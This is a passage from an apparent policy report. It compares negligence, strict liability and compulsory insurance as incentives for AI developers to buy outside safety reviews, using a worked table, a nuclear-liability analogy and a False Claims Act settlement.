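Under a negligence rule, courts make a developer pay for harm it causes only if it failed to take proper care, while under strict liability it must pay even if it was careful. Either rule can be combined with compulsory insurance, so that there is money for victims even if the developer has little of its own.

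The table applies these rules to the earlier example. It assumes that victims can trace the $10 billion of harm to the model and that they win whenever the rule allows. The developer has $1 billion in assets in every row except the last.

| Rule | What the developer and its insurer would pay | What a thorough review is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and courts accept internal testing as proper care | Nothing | $0 |
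| Negligence, and courts expect an outside review | $1 billion without a review, nothing with one | $10 million |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Strict liability with $4 billion of compulsory insurance | $5 billion | $15 million, if the insurer passes on the full saving |
| Strict liability, for a developer with at least $10 billion in assets | $10 billion | $30 million |

Only the last two values exceed the $12 million cost of the review, so strict liability without insurance gives only a rich developer enough incentive to pay for one.

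In negligence cases, courts often judge whether a company took proper care by looking at what others in its industry do, though they can find that a whole industry has been careless. As long as few developers buy deep outside reviews, a defendant can argue that internal testing alone is normal. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI could weaken that argument for their rivals, especially if the evaluators find problems that the two companies' own staff missed.

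The insurance in the fourth row has to be compulsory because a developer would not buy it voluntarily. A $4 billion policy with a 1% chance of a claim would cost at least $40 million, and in this example it would protect only the victims, since the developer would still lose its own $1 billion in a disaster. Even a law that made the developer buy the policy could not make insurers willing to sell that much cover at an affordable price.

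A legislature could instead require as much insurance as the market will sell. With a $500 million policy, the developer and its insurer would bear 15% of the harm, and the review would be worth $4.5 million. That is still below $12 million, but slightly above the $4 million that a review would cost if all rivals faced the same delay. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it made plant operators carry financial protection and limited their liability for accidents. Such a limit makes the risk easier to insure, but leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

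These rules apply only after someone has suffered harm, but the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, can apply earlier. In November 2026, the defense contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had billed the government while failing to meet its cybersecurity requirements. The allegations included inaccurate security assessments but did not identify a particular attack or data breach, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

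Government contracts could create the same kind of liability for AI developers. If a contract required four weeks of outside testing, a developer that skipped the tests and knowingly billed the government anyway could face a claim before its model hurt anyone. The government would first have to learn that the developer had skipped the tests. In LOGZONE's case, the government had sent its own assessors to check.
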